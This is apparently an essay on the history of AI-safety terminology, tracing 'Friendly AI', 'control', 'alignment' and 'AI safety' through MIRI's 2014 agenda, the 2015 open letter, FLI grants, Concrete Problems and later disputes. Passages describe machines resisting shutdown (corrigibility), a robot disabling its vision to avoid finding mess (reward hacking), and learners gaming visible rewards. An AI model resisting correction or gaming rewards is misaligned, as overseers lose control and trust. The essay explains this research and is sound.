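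The name also spread slowly at first. Christiano still preferred "AI control" in 2016, and renamed his blog from *AI Control* to *AI Alignment* sometime in the next two years. Any effect the new name had on how many people entered the field should therefore have come some years after 2014.

### The names they turned down

Bensinger said only that "Friendly AI" was dropped because the field was starting to become real and needed a new term. The objections readers raised in 2012 provide a fuller reason, which is that outsiders misunderstood the word "Friendly". *What technical problems is MIRI working on?*, an online guide, says that even Russell's textbook, in its 2009 edition, explained friendliness as "a desire not to harm humans". Yudkowsky had meant only that the machine's actions should be good for people, whatever it desired.

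The same textbook cited Yudkowsky and discussed Friendly AI five years before the switch, which suggests that the old name had not put Russell off. When Russell's essay reached Less Wrong in November 2014, one reader was surprised that a mainstream professor's views were so close to MIRI's, and others pointed out that he had held some of those views for years.

Another reader saw a commercial opportunity in Russell's wording. A company with a share-trading program that rewrites its own code would want proof that the program, after many changes, still had the goal of making money for its owners. The company would have little reason to consult an institute concerned with "the friendliness of AI", but might well consult one that studied how a machine's goals survive modification. The reader thought much of MIRI's research could be the same in both cases. In the same month as the name change,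 the reader was predicting that a new name would attract new people to the existing work.

Yudkowsky explained his own preference on Arbital, a website where he was writing an encyclopaedia of the subject. His *AI alignment* (2015) defines the field as the study of how to build very advanced machines so that using them has good results in the real world. He compared a machine to a rocket, which somebody has to point in a particular direction once it is built. "Control problem" sounded adversarial to him, as if the rocket were already pointing the wrong way and its makers had to wrestle with it.

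He objected that "AI safety" made good behaviour sound like an optional addition. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for designing bridges that don't fall down, because staying up is part of what a bridge is for. In the same way, he argued, nobody should first work out how to build an advanced AI and then look for a way to make the results good. Russell made a similar argument, pointing out that physicists who study nuclear fusion treat containment as part of their subject. The bridge comparison is a little too neat, because engineers do study bridge failures as a speciality, and governments do employ inspectors. Still, if good outcomes are part of building AI, then every AI researcher is responsible for them, and a company cannot leave them to a safety department.

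Yudkowsky began the page in March 2015 and revised it until January 2017, so some of these reasons may be afterthoughts. But they are consistent with Bensinger's recollection that MIRI disliked the term "control problem".

MIRI also deliberately shortened Russell's phrase, because "value alignment" suggested that teaching a machine human values was the whole problem, when MIRI considered it only one part. Bensinger also objected that the phrase could be read to mean that people and machines both had values that needed reconciling. Yudkowsky had long reserved "values" for what humanity truly prefers, and "goals" or "preferences" would have been more neutral words for what a machine pursues.

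Christiano, who later gave "alignment" a narrower meaning, objected that Yudkowsky's definition barely excluded anything. Most people who work on AI believe their work will help produce good outcomes, whether they study its ethics or simply make it more capable. He thought anyone who defined alignment this way could hardly complain if the word's meaning drifted. His objection is strong, because under Yudkowsky's definition people who disagree about what counts as alignment research soon end up arguing about what is good for the world.

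### The same problems under two names

If the new name changed what MIRI worked on, its December 2014 agenda should differ from what the same people had been doing under the name "Friendly AI". This comparison is the closest thing to a controlled experiment in the history of these names, because the researchers' employer and funding also stayed the same and only a few weeks separate the two vocabularies.

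Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014) is the original version of the agenda. MIRI later rewrote it as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI's reading list also dates the rewrite to 2014, so the date alone does not distinguish them. MIRI keeps superseded versions of its papers online, including the original agenda.

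Soares and Fallenstein described three challenges: building a machine that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying goals that are beneficial, and making sure the machine helps its programmers correct their mistakes. They divided these into six research problems. They cited earlier work on the same questions, such as a 2011 paper Peter de Blanc wrote for the Singularity Institute. De Blanc asked what should happen to a machine's goals when it discovers that the world is not made of the things those goals refer to.

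| Problem in the 2014 agenda | What it asks | Earlier work under the old name |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world models | How can a machine learn about a world that contains the machine itself? | De Blanc's 2011 paper |
| Decision theory | Which action is best when others can predict the choice? | Research on cooperating programs, from 2011 |
| Logical uncertainty | How likely is a mathematical statement that one has had no time to check? | The workshop of November 2012 |
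| Vingean reflection | How can a machine trust a successor cleverer than itself? | The Löbian obstacle, from 2012–13 |
| Corrigibility | How can people build a machine that lets them correct it or switch it off? | The paper of October 2014 |
| Value learning | How can a machine learn what people want? | Dewey's 2011 paper |

Work on decision theory continued through both renamings. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose a program plays against an exact copy of itself. If it considers only physical causes, it will conclude that its choice cannot affect the copy's choice, and will betray. The copy will do the same, and both will do worse than if they had cooperated. Under a better theory, the program would recognise that both must choose alike, but this idea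 is hard to make precise. Soares and Fallenstein asked what should happen if the other program is written in a different language, or makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), subtitled "A Case Study in Friendly AI Research", traces one attempt to make progress on this. In December 2011 Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer in Zurich, posted a formal model of a new decision theory on Less Wrong. Two months later Nisan Stiennon, a graduate student at Stanford, used it to prove a result about cooperation. LaVictoire then tried to formalise an older theory of Yudkowsky's. Slepnev found a fatal flaw in his attempt in August 2012, and LaVictoire fixed it in September. At MIRI's workshop in April 2013, participants generalised the work to a class of programs that read each other's code and act on what they can prove about each other. Christiano devised one that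 cooperates with suitable partners and that nobody can exploit.

LaVictoire released the final paper in January 2014. That December, Soares and Fallenstein cited it as a promising result for aligning machines. The project had begun when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute. Its contributors had been doing what MIRI called Friendly AI research throughout, and the same mathematics was later treated as alignment research without any changes.

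Logical uncertainty had an even longer history. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a box containing an elaborate machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone might know exactly how the machine is built and still be unable to work out where the ball will go. A reasoner in this position needs probabilities for statements that are already certainly true or false. A standard approach spreads the probability over all complete and consistent theories of logic, but no reasoner with limited time can do this exactly. Mathematicians had studied the probability of logical sentences since the 1950s and 1960s, without calling it Friendly AI or alignment. By 2013 they had defined a desirable starting distribution and proved that no program could even approximate it.

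Corrigibility is the newest problem on the list, and the one that most obviously concerns dangerous machines. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal while off. One possible fix is to reward it for shutting down when somebody presses a button, but if the reward is too large, the machine will try to get the button pressed, and if it is too small, the machine will try to prevent that. The machine also has to pass the right behaviour on to any machines it builds. Stuart Armstrong proposed making the machine indifferent to whether anyone presses the button, which solved only part of the problem.

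MIRI had announced this paper in October as Friendly AI research. The abstract mentions neither Friendly AI nor alignment, so MIRI could include the paper in its alignment agenda two months later, changing only its own description of the work.

The agenda even reused Yudkowsky's smiley-face example from 2004 in a new form. In the new version, a machine learns from pictures of happy people and builds crowds of simple mechanical figures that imitate happiness. Both versions illustrate how a machine may learn something that fits its training data but has little to do with what people care about.

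The new name therefore had no visible effect on the problems MIRI chose in 2014. The institute had been planning the agenda since at least June, and the name came in only during the last weeks of drafting, when it had little chance to change the plan. Although this is strong evidence about the name's immediate effect, it is weak evidence about any later effect, because a name would presumably influence research through people who hear it before they choose their problems.

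Soares and Fallenstein admitted that some readers thought their agenda sounded like general AI theory and expected more about constraining machines or teaching them values. They answered with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play by searching the tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but a practical shortcut is hard to judge without knowing the full search it approximates. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar theory for general intelligence before anyone built it. They also left out subjects that already had plenty of researchers, such as the formal verification of programs. These choices don't follow from the word "alignment" and would have made equal sense in an agenda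 for Friendly AI.

### Postponing coherent extrapolated volition

One important difference between the agenda and the Friendly AI of 2004 was that CEV, once Yudkowsky's answer to what a Friendly AI should want, now took up only a short passage near the end. There, Soares and Fallenstein mentioned a proposal in Bostrom's book that a machine should work out what its operators would conclude if they had more information and more time to think. They called this difficult to formalise and said that its problems still belonged largely to philosophy, though they noted that Christiano had sketched one way to do it.

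Bensinger attributes MIRI's retreat from CEV to the rise of deep learning, in which engineers train large neural networks instead of writing out rules. AI was improving so quickly that humanity would not have time to settle the details of CEV. Deep learning also produced systems that were much harder to analyse and direct than Yudkowsky had expected in 2001. MIRI still regarded some version of CEV as the ultimate goal, but it wanted the first very capable machine to perform only a "pivotal act", the minimum necessary to prevent other AIs from destroying the world a few months later.

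To keep moral philosophy out of the discussion, MIRI chose a test case that it considered extremely simple. An AI must produce two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level, without doing anything strange or disruptive along the way. To do this safely, the AI would have to be powerful, obedient and limited in its side effects, but it would not need a theory of what makes a good life.

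One critic replied to Bensinger that a machine built for a pivotal act would be a superintelligent weapon and that the plan would be a global coup. Bensinger had in mind something gentler, such as using AI to create digital copies of human minds that could then finish the work on CEV. He added that he no longer considered pivotal acts the best way forward and preferred an international halt. Still, the exchange illustrates that by postponing CEV, MIRI gave up on a machine that would act for everyone, because one that carries out a single decisive task acts for whoever chose the task.

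MIRI had reasons to postpone CEV under either name, though the new name might have made this retreat easier. One can align a machine with any target, including making a pair of strawberries, whereas "Friendly" implies goodwill towards people. But the old name did not depend on CEV, which Yudkowsky proposed three years after he defined Friendly AI, and in 2004 he complained that discussions of what a Friendly AI should want were a distraction. Bensinger's explanation may also oversimplify the cause, since the agenda that set CEV aside mentioned the difficulty of the philosophy and not the speed of deep learning.

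Deep learning had a clearer effect on MIRI's second agenda, released in July 2016, which assumed that advanced AI might resemble existing machine-learning systems. MIRI kept two broad aims from 2014, specifying the right objective and limiting the damage from a wrong one, but applied them to eight new research areas, many of which already interested machine-learning researchers. A talk that MIRI published about the project explained that people may be unable to judge whether a very capable system's action was good, and that a system may meet an ambiguous case its training examples did not cover. MIRI had kept its existing problems when it renamed the field in 2014, so this substantially new set came two years after the new name.

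### Two readings of one word

The best evidence that the word itself had an effect concerns Russell. Bensinger believes that Russell and MIRI had always understood "Friendly AI" in moderately different ways, and discovered this only gradually, after both had begun to talk about alignment. Russell wanted to give a machine good goals that defer to human wishes, while MIRI wanted to get good results by any technical means, including limiting what the machine can do and "boxing" it (cutting it off from the outside world). MIRI could therefore count a machine as a success even if it behaved well only because it was boxed and did not share anybody's values.

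In slides for a talk about value alignment, Russell described a machine that begins with many hypotheses about what people want and learns from the enormous record of what they do. Because it is uncertain, it explores cautiously. He acknowledged that people are irrational and weak-willed and that values differ between cultures. In a later essay for Edge, he proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone's behaviour and infers the reward they are pursuing. He thought research on value alignment was worthwhile even without any danger of extinction, because household robots and self-driving cars would need to share many human values. In slides for a talk at MIRI, he still used the term "value misalignment".

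A shared word could make such a difference last. Readers could look up Yudkowsky's 2001 definition of "Friendly AI", but "alignment" had two groups of users and no agreed definition from the start, so each group could go on thinking that the other meant the same thing. Bensinger suspects that the confusion also contributed to the later division between MIRI's broad sense and Christiano's intent alignment.

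This argument has two problems. The disagreement is older than the word, since in 2009 Russell's textbook had already described friendliness as a desire. Russell had also published a paper on inverse reinforcement learning with Andrew Ng in 2000, so he would probably have worked on the same problems in 2015 whatever he called them.

MIRI's usage was also less clear than Bensinger remembered. The agenda defined an aligned system as one that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Christiano pointed out that this definition is about goals, which was supposed to be Russell's reading. In the same introduction, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that reliable and error-tolerant designs are beneficial only if they are also aligned, as though alignment were one requirement among several. They later warned that a machine with a faulty decision theory might act badly "even if otherwise aligned with human interests".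 Yet they also treated the whole agenda as work on alignment. So the word had both a broad and a narrow meaning inside MIRI before Russell's usage could have caused the confusion.

The confusion has lasted. A critic on the political science blog Duck of Minerva pressed people in AI on what they meant by "value-aligned" and found that they usually meant the user's values, although Russell had written about the values of the human race. The critic thought "preference" would be more accurate. Hu's *Value Alignment* (2026), a Stanford course lecture, presents four interpretations. An aligned machine might do what people intend, what they prefer, what is in their best interest or what is morally right. These can conflict, as when a chatbot flatters a user who enjoys it. The clearest effect of the word "alignment" was that people who disagreed about the task could believe they were discussing the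 same thing.

### From human interests to the operators

In December 2014 MIRI called a system "aligned" if it reliably pursued beneficial goals, and the title of its agenda referred to human interests. By July 2016 it was using "aligned" as shorthand for "aligned with the interests of the operators". One might conclude from these two definitions that MIRI had gone from trying to help humanity to trying to help a system's operators.

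The narrower idea was there from the start, however. Drafts from before the switch mentioned the programmers' intentions. In the finished agenda, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that a machine must learn and act on its operators' preferences, and added in a footnote that one might instead choose all humans or all sapient creatures. They warned that a few people with complete control of a superintelligent machine would face an extraordinary moral hazard, and urged its designers to consider the interests of all humanity, but then left the philosophical questions aside. A year and a half later, MIRI had moved the reference to operators from the argument into the definition.

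There was a practical case for narrowing the definition. Before a machine can serve humanity, its makers must be able to get it to do what they intend, and MIRI's research was mostly about that earlier step. The narrower definition also makes clear that a perfectly aligned machine can do terrible things if its owner wants it to, which the word "Friendly" would have obscured.

Yudkowsky kept the broad meaning. Six months after the 2016 agenda, he was still revising his Arbital page, which defined alignment in terms of good outcomes. According to Bensinger, he worried that a purely operator-centred definition would put off young people like his earlier self. They would conclude that alignment was for sober professionals who wanted to make AI useful to the powerful, and that anyone who hoped to make it good for the world should go elsewhere. Bensinger offered no examples of people who had left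 the field or stayed away because of such a definition.

Bensinger proposed accepting that the word was ambiguous and distinguishing three projects: making an AI try to do what its user wants, getting it to perform a few difficult tasks safely, and having it work out how to make the future good. He wished the last two had better names. He also blamed MIRI for some of the confusion. MIRI had written about pivotal acts on Arbital but had not tried very hard to publicise its ideas, and many people came to see alignment research as good in itself, with only a vague idea of the plan it was meant to serve.

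The mathematical problems of 2014 eventually got a narrower name, "agent foundations". MIRI used it in the title of the rewritten agenda, and the forum it had announced for Friendly AI became the Agent Foundations Forum around 2015. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, a website of that name replaced it in 2018. Work on the Löbian obstacle, which had been Friendly AI research at the start of 2014, was by then a specialty within one branch of alignment.

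## "AI safety" as a name for machine-learning researchers

While MIRI was adopting "alignment" as a name for its mathematical research, others were raising the same worry with mainstream AI researchers in milder words. On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young nonprofit based in Boston, published an open letter in favour of "robust and beneficial" AI. Over the next two years, machine-learning researchers who took up the subject mostly began calling it "AI safety".

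In 2011 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had already proposed a discipline of "AI safety engineering" as an alternative to teaching machines to make ethical decisions. He challenged his colleagues to build systems that could prove themselves safe even while improving their own programs. A year later, readers preferred "Center for AI Safety" among the candidate names for the Singularity Institute. Both uses concerned machines far more capable than any that existed, but after 2015 people increasingly applied the word "safety" to existing machines.

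### What the 2015 letter asked for

The signatories observed that AI was advancing steadily and might help to eradicate disease and poverty. They recommended more research on making capable systems robust and beneficial, by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They wanted economists, lawyers and philosophers to join computer scientists in this work. The letter does not use the words "safety", "alignment", "superintelligence" or "extinction", and its strongest warning is about "potential pitfalls".

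The research priorities attached to the letter were more specific. Russell and colleagues started with short-term matters such as AI's effect on the economy, the law on self-driving cars, and autonomous weapons. They also set out four technical aims. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification, and validity means making sure that a system that meets its specification doesn't behave badly. Security is protection against attack, and control is people's ability to correct a system once it is running. They later applied the same four aims to machines that surpass humans at most intellectual tasks. The document therefore included the founders' old worry, but a researcher could sign the letter without sharing it.

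CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the letter's first signatories. They included Russell, several people at Google, all three founders of the AI company DeepMind and the president of the main American AI association. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser signed too, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, three pioneers of deep learning. The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures by the time *AI Magazine* printed it and eventually passed 11,000. In 2012 the Singularity Institute had worried that its name alone made academics dismiss it, and little more than two years later its staff were on the same list as the leaders of the field. But signing carried no obligations, and the text was so mild that it is hard to say what the signatories had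 agreed to beyond the subject's general importance.

### Who received the first grants

Four days after the letter came out, Musk pledged $10 million for research, most of it technical (CSER 2015). According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the researchers' agreement had moved him to give. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said. The phrase "AI safety" does not appear in the letter. Musk used it in his summary, and the institute put it in the headline announcing the grants. Musk may well have given the money anyway, since he was already an adviser to CSER and had attended the Puerto Rico conference that preceded the letter.

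About 300 teams applied, requesting about $100 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute (2015). FLI chose 37 and planned to give them about $7 million. Roughly 21 of the projects were technical. Three of these were about learning people's preferences from their behaviour, and others were about proving software correct, getting machines to explain their decisions, and detecting when a neural network is likely to be wrong. The remaining projects covered strategy, economics, ethics, legal liability, weapons, conferences and education. By far the largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a research centre on AI strategy and policy. Fallenstein at MIRI received money to study what her proposal called the "AI alignment problem", so the programme funded work under both names.

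Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that the funder added $1,186,000 to Musk's money because it regarded these as the first grants explicitly intended for mainstream academic work on the subject. But many of the recipients were not new to it. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) says that eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and that these recipients would have been somewhat likely to do similar work without the money. One grant went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which had taken over the Singularity Institute's courses in 2012, and another went to its summer programme. That leaves up to 27 projects for people from outside this circle, although some, such as Russell's, were also led by people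 who already worked on the subject.

By then Open Philanthropy had also become more concerned that some applicants might describe their work as relevant to AI safety and then do what they would have done anyway. Drexler had made the same complaint about nanotechnology. The staff gave no examples, and it is hard to tell relabelling from expertise. For instance, André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon had already used his verification software on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and proposed to extend it to systems that contain AI. He was continuing his old work, but also applying a proven method to a problem that few people in the field could have tackled.

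The grants were too small to redirect many careers. The multi-year projects received about $60,000 a year on average, which Open Philanthropy estimated was less than the cost of one graduate student. FLI had told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why deep learning, then the fastest-moving part of AI, was under-represented among the winners.

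### Five problems and a cleaning robot

In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out an agenda specific to deep learning, listing five research problems that machine-learning researchers could start on at once. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, and John Schulman worked at OpenAI, then a new laboratory. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and Christiano was at Berkeley. The paper illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

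| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | It knocks over a vase because that is quicker |
| Avoiding reward hacking | The system finds an easy way to score well that defeats the purpose | It disables its vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | People can check only a few of the system's decisions | It has to tell a stray sweet wrapper from a stray phone without always asking |
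| Safe exploration | The system does damage while learning by trial and error | It puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Robustness to distributional shift | The world differs from the training data | It cleans a factory floor by rules it learned in an office |

They considered several ways to prevent side effects. One was to penalise the robot according to how far the room had moved from its original state, but then the robot would also resist changes made by other people or by nature. Another was to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That fails if the robot is carrying a heavy box, because suddenly doing nothing is dangerous. A third was to limit the robot's "empowerment", a measure of how much information its possible actions could carry about the future state of its surroundings. But by this measure, a button that cuts power to a million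 homes counts as only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not.

Several of these problems came from the older field. Amodei and colleagues credited Armstrong with an earlier, informal version of the side-effects problem. They described reward hacking as a generalisation of "wireheading", in which a machine tampers with its own reward signal, and noted that MIRI had studied this. Yudkowsky's smiley-face example fits the same description. The accidents with the vase and the mop are much smaller, but researchers can test remedies for them on a computer.

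Amodei and colleagues openly kept superintelligence out of the paper. They wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and mentioned that public discussions often used "AI safety" for efforts to prevent them. They argued that people can discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios, which can lead to unnecessary speculation. They covered MIRI and Bostrom's institute in a short passage near the end, headed "Futurist Community". *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), the announcement on Google's research blog, described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative". Still, Amodei and colleagues expected the five problems to matter more as AI improved, and thought that work on them would probably help with long-term risks too.

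This caution suited the audience. In the summer of 2016, Ariel Conn of FLI watched four White House meetings on AI and noticed that researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues, but then brought up control, transparency and bias when they described their own work. *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference*, written by a participant in one of the meetings, reports that superintelligence came up less often than more mundane subjects, even though the meeting had "safety" in its title.

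Others quickly took up the problems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), from DeepMind, introduced small simulated worlds that test a learning system for side effects, reward gaming, unsafe exploration and failure under distributional shift. It also tested whether people can interrupt the system, a problem related to corrigibility in MIRI's 2014 agenda. Two standard learning algorithms became good at earning the visible reward but failed the tests where that reward did not capture what the designers wanted. This was unsurprising, since nothing in the algorithms addressed the difference. A machine-learning researcher could now work on a version of MIRI's problem and measure progress without holding any opinion about superintelligence.

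### Was the name a strategy?

The AI researcher David Krueger helped promote the term "AI existential safety" in reaction to the dilution of "AI safety". In 2026 he argued that people worried about extinction had adopted the earlier name around 2015 to make their concern respectable, by broadening it to include such things as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. He gave *Concrete Problems* as an example. He thought the strategy had partly worked, and mentioned a fellow research director at the British government's AI institute who called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher.

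Amodei described his motives differently at the time. In an interview published that August, Conn's *Transcript* (2016), he said his interest began with the failures of systems he had worked with. A speech recogniser trained on unaccented American voices in quiet rooms did terribly with accents or background noise. At Google, he saw the harm done when the company's photo software labelled black people as gorillas. When he looked for research on such failures, he found it scattered among unrelated papers. He also found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but wanted to stick to the kinds of systems people were building. He described his paper as a middle ground between the research on existing failures and their work.

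Krueger was writing ten years later, knowing that the name had been diluted, and his account is partly an inference about other people's intentions. But he was close to events, since Amodei and colleagues thanked him for detailed comments on their paper. Half of the paper's authors also had ties to FLI's grant programme, which was created by people worried about superintelligence, and this supports his account. Amodei, as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, had sat on the panel that reviewed FLI's applications in 2015. Christiano worked on the paper with one of FLI's grants, and Steinhardt had received another for a summer programme. Amodei's account could still be true, because he may have cared about both brittle speech recognisers and extinction, and have thought that the same research would help with both.

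The field's scope also broadened before the meaning of "AI safety" did. The 2015 letter already covered topics from unemployment to superintelligence, but under the phrase "robust and beneficial". The older, narrower meaning of "AI safety" survived among people close to the field, so two people who said they worked on AI safety could mean different things. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (February 2017) counted only organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. As late as 2021, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* described AI safety as a field concerned with the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, and cited *Concrete Problems* as the field's landmark paper.

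### The book, the donation and deep learning

AI Impacts estimated that spending on AI safety rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. Bostrom's institute and MIRI did almost all the work in 2014, but by 2016 more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme. The figures are rough, particularly for companies, and may overstate the growth, because a researcher who left a poorly funded nonprofit for OpenAI could cost about ten times as much without doing ten times the work.

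Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had given researchers a respectable book to cite. Peter (2016), in an investor's blog post titled *The AI Safety Landscape*, credited it with most of the increase in the number of people willing to express concern. He thought it looked academic and neutral enough to quote, unlike Yudkowsky's similar arguments. He gave less credit to MIRI for moving closer to mainstream machine learning, and none to the name "AI safety". The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* also linked the growth of Bostrom's institute to the book, but Oxford was not an impartial source because Bostrom was a professor there.

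Musk's money accounts for most of the new organisations. AI Impacts assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing in 2015 and 37% of their grants in 2016. On that assumption, the grants account for about $2.5 million of the $3.3 million increase in spending in 2016. They did not contribute to the near-doubling of spending in 2015, which came mostly from growth at MIRI and the first efforts by companies. *Concrete Problems* did not contribute to it either, because it came out in June 2016.

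Progress in deep learning probably mattered most to the companies. It had drawn Amodei into AI and shown him how deep-learning systems fail, and he became more worried as researchers began using them to control physical equipment. But the companies' safety teams were still tiny. At the end of 2016, AI Impacts estimated that DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and that OpenAI and Google Brain each had the equivalent of between 0.5 and 1.5.

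These causes are hard to separate. Musk had praised Bostrom's book before he paid for the grants, and FLI says the letter persuaded him to pay. If so, the letter's careful wording helped bring in the money, because leading researchers might not have signed a letter about extinction. This is the most plausible way that word choice contributed to the growth of these years, but the words were "robust and beneficial", not "AI safety", which became common among machine-learning researchers after the growth had started.

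Respectability may also have lost MIRI some support. Peter observed that by the end of 2016 its usual donors were giving no more than before, although it had won its first large grant from Open Philanthropy. He suspected that people had given partly out of loyalty to one side in a dispute between those who feared AI and those who promoted it, and that this loyalty weakened once the two sides began to sound alike.

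### Whom the name left out

Researchers who study bias, privacy and discrimination in existing AI systems mostly call their field AI ethics. The incident with Google's photo software is a standard example of what they study, and it was also one of Amodei's reasons for taking up AI safety. It was an accident as *Concrete Problems* defined the term, because it was unintended harm caused by a poorly designed system. Amodei and colleagues strongly supported research on fairness, but they treated it as a separate topic from safety and listed it near the end of the paper, alongside privacy and security.

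The two groups came into open conflict in March 2023, when FLI published another letter, which called on AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Researchers in AI ethics objected that it drew attention to speculative dangers and away from harm that AI companies were already doing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) described the dispute in *Views on AI aren't binary* in order to calm it, starting with the terminology. If "safety" refers only to the risk of extinction, it implies that a biased system used by the police is not a safety matter for the people it harms. "Alignment" can be a euphemism, because someone who loses a job or a loan to a biased program has suffered more than a "misalignment". The word also suggests bringing two well-defined things into line, but people disagree with one another, their wishes often conflict with their interests,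 and disadvantaged people may learn to want less than they should have.

Bristow and colleagues were just as critical of the other side's vocabulary. "Ethics" is a misleading name for one camp, because concern for people in the distant future is also an ethical view. "Short-term" can sound belittling when applied to problems that will last a long time, such as discrimination, and "long-term" lets people who use it congratulate themselves on their foresight.

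A change of name would not have settled the disagreements between AI ethics and AI safety researchers. Many ethics researchers thought uncontrollable AI very unlikely or impossible, and saw talk of it as free advertising for AI companies. They complained that safety researchers were mostly highly educated white men from well-off backgrounds, attracted too much money and attention, and belittled other people's expertise. Safety researchers replied that their critics insulted them instead of arguing, and that working only on present harms might be like rearranging deckchairs on the *Titanic*. Bristow and colleagues warned that many people in both groups don't fit these stereotypes, and pointed out that the two sides support many of the same policies.

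The mathematician Olle Häggström, who places himself mainly on the safety side, gave a fuller reply in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He expected to find each group telling the other to be quiet, but found that such demands came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He also questioned whether attention to one field harms the other, since it could make people take all the effects of AI more seriously. He cited two preliminary studies. In one, AI ethics seemed to gain attention and resources in the months after the 2023 letter, although many other things had changed too. In the other, an experiment, people who had first learned about AI safety concerns became more supportive of action on the problems AI ethics researchers study.

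Häggström wanted to drop "near-term" and "long-term" because many experts thought the supposedly long-term danger might arrive within the decade. He answered the complaint about resources better than the complaint about the word "safety", which he still reserved for work mainly on existential risk, the usage that Bristow and colleagues had criticised.

### Two sets of co-authors

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separately safety and ethics researchers publish. From 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. They then mapped who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with a single paper, and found that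 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

Roytburg and Miller also found the separation when they followed chains of co-authors. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. The figure rose to 21.5% when they kept the same network but shuffled the researchers' labels at random, a real but modest difference.

The links between safety and ethics research depend heavily on a few people, but most of this dependence reflects how these researchers collaborate in general and has little to do with the division between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, which they took as a sign that the connection was fragile. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 52.9%.

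Roytburg and Miller also sorted researchers by their vocabulary. Just over half of the 4,564 authors in their network had used keywords from both lists, so the result depends on how one treats this group. Two researchers who both want to know why a system does what it does might be placed in different fields because one writes about "transparency" and the other about "interpretability".

The study cannot show that the name "AI safety" caused the separation, because it begins in 2020 and because AI ethics grew out of different disciplines with their own conferences. Two earlier research agendas offer a small comparison. FLI's "robust and beneficial" programme of 2015 included research on legal liability, autonomous weapons and the future of work, none of which is among the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016).

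## "Alignment" comes to mean making language models do what users want

In February 2016 Christiano still called his blog *AI Control*. In *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* (2016), he described it as speculation about the design of safe and efficient AI systems, and credited FLI with supporting it. That November, in *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* (Christiano, 2016), he defined three terms, each narrower than the one before. Safety covered all the risks from AI, control meant getting an AI to try to do the right thing, and value alignment meant understanding how to build an AI that shares human preferences.

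Christiano changed his terminology in 2017, after Bensinger objected to "control" in a long email exchange between Christiano and several people at MIRI. Bensinger suggested "AI alignment" as a name for what Bostrom had called the second principal-agent problem, the problem of how the people who build a machine can get it to act on their behalf. Christiano agreed and renamed his blog *AI Alignment*, but he went on studying the problem he had been calling control. He later thought he had probably misunderstood what Bensinger meant by "alignment."

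### A well-meaning assistant

Christiano set out his meaning in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* on 7 April 2018. An AI is aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He had in mind a human assistant who is doing their best. An assistant who buys apples because they think H likes them is still aligned, even if H prefers oranges. So is one who misreads an instruction, or who accidentally builds an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Teaching the assistant more about H would make them more useful but no more aligned, because the definition concerns only motives.

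Christiano admitted that the definition was very imprecise, partly because it is unclear what it means for a program to try to do something. He thought a trained system might not be trying to achieve what its makers trained it to achieve, just as people do not try to have as many descendants as possible even though evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness. He found "what H wants" even harder to define, and considered clarifying it part of the alignment problem.

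"Alignment" also covered slightly less than "control." A machine locked in a secure box may be under control even if it doesn't want to help, but it isn't aligned. Christiano saw alignment as one approach to the control problem, that of preventing conflict between the machine and its operator.

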